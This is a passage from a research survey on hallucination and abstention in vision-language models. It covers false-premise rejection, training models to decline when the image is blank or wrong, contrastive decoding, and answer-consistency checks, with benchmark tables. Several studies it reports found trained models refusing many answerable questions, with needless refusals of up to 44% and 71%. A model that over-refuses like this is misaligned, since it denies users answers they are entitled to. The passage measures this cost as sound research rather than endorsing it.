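Both models became far better at rejecting false premises, but they also came to reject more than a quarter of the true ones. In signal detection theory, d' measures how well a model tells true premises from false ones, and c measures its overall tendency to reject premises if accepting one counts as "yes". On CP-Bench, Qwen2-VL's d' rose from 0.30 to 1.19 and its c rose from −1.02 to +0.08. CP-Bench's questions closely resemble the training questions, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

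On direct questions about objects, by contrast, training made LLaVA more willing to say "no" without making it better at detecting objects, as one would expect from a method that trains only the language model. Its sensitivity (d') for present and likely absent objects was 1.85 before training and 1.90 afterwards, while its response bias (c) moved from −0.71 to −0.06. In three further runs that used only pairs with particular weights, recognition of present objects varied from 75% to 88%, but d' stayed between 1.86 and 1.89.

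The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 53.0% to 14.8%, but its score on the perception part of MME, a general benchmark, fell by 12%. Qwen2-VL's score on that part fell by less than 1%.

### Training a model to decline

Models must abstain when a question has a false premise, and also when it asks about a real object but the image doesn't show the answer. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 questions of four kinds: questions that need outside information, false premises, vague wording, and matters of opinion or philosophy. On average, the models declined only 21.3% of them. The benchmark includes only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, so the average is lower than it would be on an unselected set.

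A third of the questions concern opinion or philosophy, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings. A model can reasonably discuss that without inventing anything about the picture, so a low refusal rate on those questions isn't good evidence that it is disposed to answer. Better evidence comes from 1,000 questions that the researchers repeated with damaged images. Adding random noise generally made the five models tested decline less often, even though it left less of the image visible.

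Zhu and colleagues trained three models on honest refusals mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples from RLHF-V. Supervised fine-tuning raised InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate from 13.1% to 95.7%, and DPO raised it to 96.9%. DPO had much weaker effects on the two InternVL3 models that Suresh and colleagues trained, so how well a model learns to abstain must also depend on the data and training settings.

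Fine-tuning often worsened the reasons models gave for declining. On a scale from 1 to 10, InternVL2.5-2B's explanations scored 6.5 before fine-tuning, 3.6 after it, and 6.8 with DPO. The main results don't include a needless-refusal rate. Accuracy on MMMU dropped by less than two points in these two models, but that benchmark is mostly multiple-choice, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would wrongly decline an open question.

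*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* measures both kinds of error. Its method, TIDE, includes four versions of each training question: one with the right image, one with a blank image, one with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and one with an unrelated image. The model learns to answer the first and decline the rest. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on other mixtures to find out which examples mattered:

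| Training examples | Answers despite a blank or wrong image, % | Needless refusals, % | Correct answers with the right image, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Right images only | 96.4 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Right and blank images | 61.1 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 0.4 | 56.8 |
| Right images, some with false premises | 73.9 | 1.4 | 54.0 |
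| All four versions | 6.1 | 22.2 | 51.8 |

Training on right images alone more than doubled the rate of unsupported answers. The training used no preference data, so this result supports the idea that ordinary question-and-answer data can teach a model to answer regardless of the evidence. Part of the increase may come from a terser style, since just telling the untrained model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%.

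A model that had learned to decline unanswerable questions about the right image still answered most questions when the image was blank or wrong. Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the mirage rate was still 91.6% on both kinds of wrong image. OpenAI's rewards for admitting that an input was missing also seem to have worked best in situations similar to the training tasks.

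The increase in needless refusals varied widely. Across four training runs of the full method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in random seed, the average rate of unsupported answers on the final test fell from 45.0% to 9.4%, while the average rate of needless refusals rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. Needless refusals in individual runs ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run with InternVL3-8B reduced unsupported answers to 2.9%, but the model then refused 44.3% of the questions it should have answered.

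Developers can adjust the balance between needless refusals and unsupported answers after training. In one Qwen run, lowering the probability of the token that begins a refusal reduced needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with unsupported answers at 10.3%. Developers could instead set the balance during training by penalizing wrong answers.

The trained model's refusals did depend on the image. The refusal rate of a version trained on all four kinds of example rose from 22.2% to 74.8% as the researchers blurred the correct photographs. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, noise made untrained models refuse less often.

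### Contrastive decoding and its limits

Developers can also intervene while a model is answering, without retraining it. Visual contrastive decoding, a method from 2023, contrasts the real image v with a noisy copy v_n. Each possible next token t gets the score

s(t) = (1 + α) · s(t | v) − α · s(t | v_n)

Here s(t | v) is the token's original score, before conversion to a probability, and α sets the strength of the contrast. The method keeps only tokens that are already plausible with the real image.

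Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5 with the real image, but 2.4 and 1.0 with the noisy copy. With α set to 1, the new scores are 1.6 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", so the answer changes to "no". If the preference for an answer grows when the image gets worse, the method treats that as a sign of guessing.

Contrastive decoding doesn't remove a bias that is equally strong in both runs. If a token scores 2.0 with both images, its new score is 2 × 2.0 − 2.0, which is still 2.0. A false premise appears in the prompt in both runs, so the contrast may do little to counter it. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, contrastive decoding raised the rate at which LLaVA rejected false premises only from 5.9% to 7.7%, and Qwen2-VL's rate from 58.0% to 58.4%.

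Contrastive decoding's other results were no better overall. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE fell from 87.6% to 84.6%, while Qwen2-VL's rose from 86.9% to 88.3%. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object stayed at 53% for LLaVA and rose from 37.8% to 49.0% for Qwen2-VL. The researchers used random sampling for contrastive decoding but always took the most likely token for the other methods, which may explain some of the losses. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA with the method had a slightly lower F1 on POPE (84.5 against 85.1) but fewer hallucinations on MMHal-Bench (58% against 62%). Together with Bendre and colleagues' finding that a constant shift towards "yes" did more than three such methods, these results only weakly support contrastive decoding as a remedy for neglect.

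### Comparing answers with and without the image

A more direct check is to ask the question again without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose that a system do this before it replies and look for answers that barely change. It has to compare several answers, because two invented answers could differ by chance and pass the check.

*MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to heart tests. Its system combines three specialist models, for electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance scans, with a coordinating program that sends each question to the right specialist. The program compares the specialist's answer with the answers the specialist gives when the question is rephrased and when the image is removed. Asadi and colleagues report that the individual specialists had mirage rates comparable to those of frontier models, while the whole system had a rate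 of zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

MARCUS also correctly answered 70% of questions that combined several heart tests, compared with 22% for GPT-5 Thinking. The specialists' training on over 13 million images and signals probably explains more of that gap than the check does. A system can also easily reach a mirage rate of zero by rejecting too many inputs, so the value of that result depends on how often the system rejects real scans.

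Comparing answers with and without the image can also reject correct, grounded answers, because some, such as the colour of a banana, are easy to guess without it. Ordinary software can check whether a request contains an image at all, but blank and mismatched images are harder to detect.

Some detectors examine the image or the model's activations instead. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests models with related, unrelated and blank or noisy images, and checks how well the image matches the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers by comparing them with the model's answers without the image, then trains a probe to predict the label from internal activations. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares several run-time methods with its own training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

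| Method | Answers despite a blank or wrong image, % | Needless refusals, % |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0 | 38.0 |
| Model first judges whether the image fits | 0.8 | 71.4 |
| SigLIP checks whether the image fits | 6.0 | 25.8 |
| Probe of internal activations | 5.4 | 38.2 |
| TIDE training | 6.0 | 29.2 |

The SigLIP check caught unsuitable images as well as the trained model did and refused slightly fewer valid ones. But the trained model answered 45.4% of questions about valid images correctly, compared with 38.4% with the SigLIP check and 40.2% with the probe. A detector can only discard answers, while training can also change them. At the same rate of needless refusals, training let through fewer unsupported answers than the SigLIP check on most of the other models in the study.

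### When the remedy doesn't fit the cause

Abstention training can't improve a model's visual perception. On HallusionBench, which includes misleading and edited images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.2% of questions correctly before TIDE and 56.7% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a model can't read a small sign, successful abstention training will make it abstain instead of guessing. Its hallucination rate will fall, but the user still won't know what the sign says. A developer who looks only at that rate could wrongly conclude that the model's perception has improved.

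Better vision doesn't stop a model from answering questions about absent images either. Without an image, an encoder has no input, and from a blank image it can at most detect that the image is blank. Among the untrained models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, InternVL3.5-8B answered 55.8% of questions about the right images correctly, compared with 28.0% for LLaVA-NeXT. Yet InternVL also gave more unsupported answers about blank and wrong images (76.0% against 49.4%). This shows that better visual accuracy can accompany a higher rate of unsupported answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of better vision, because the models differ in more than their encoders.

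Extra image tokens can also fail on real photographs. In Ding and colleagues' counting test, the extra tokens improved the model's bounding boxes much more than its answers, as one would expect if the model doesn't use the objects it has located when it answers. Training against false premises would address that fault only if the wrong number came from the prompt.

The table matches each intervention with one test where results should improve and one where they should stay about the same. "Measured" means a study ran the test, whether or not the result matched the expectation. "Predicted" means the entry is based only on how the method works.

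| Cause | Intervention | Test that should improve | Test that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of perception | More image tokens | Small-object questions where the model had drawn wrong boxes: 49% to 78% correct (measured) | Missing-image test (predicted) |
| Unstable reading of visible detail | P²-DPO | POPE with noisy images: F1 more than 4 points higher (measured) | Missing-image test (predicted) |
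| Image neglect caused by a false premise | HalluVL-DPO | LLaVA's rejection of false premises: 5.9% to 84.7% (measured) | LLaVA's d' for objects: 1.85 to 1.90 (measured) |
| Image neglect caused by guessing from context | Contrastive decoding | LLaVA's accuracy on POPE: 87.6% to 84.6%, so no gain (measured) | LLaVA's rejection of false premises: 5.9% to 7.7% (measured) |
| Answering disposition | Training with blank and wrong images | Unsupported answers about such images: 45.0% to 9.4% (measured) | HallusionBench: 56.2% to 56.7% correct (measured) |
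| Answering disposition | Comparison with answers given without the image | Missing-image test: no mirages in MARCUS (measured) | Small-object questions (predicted) |
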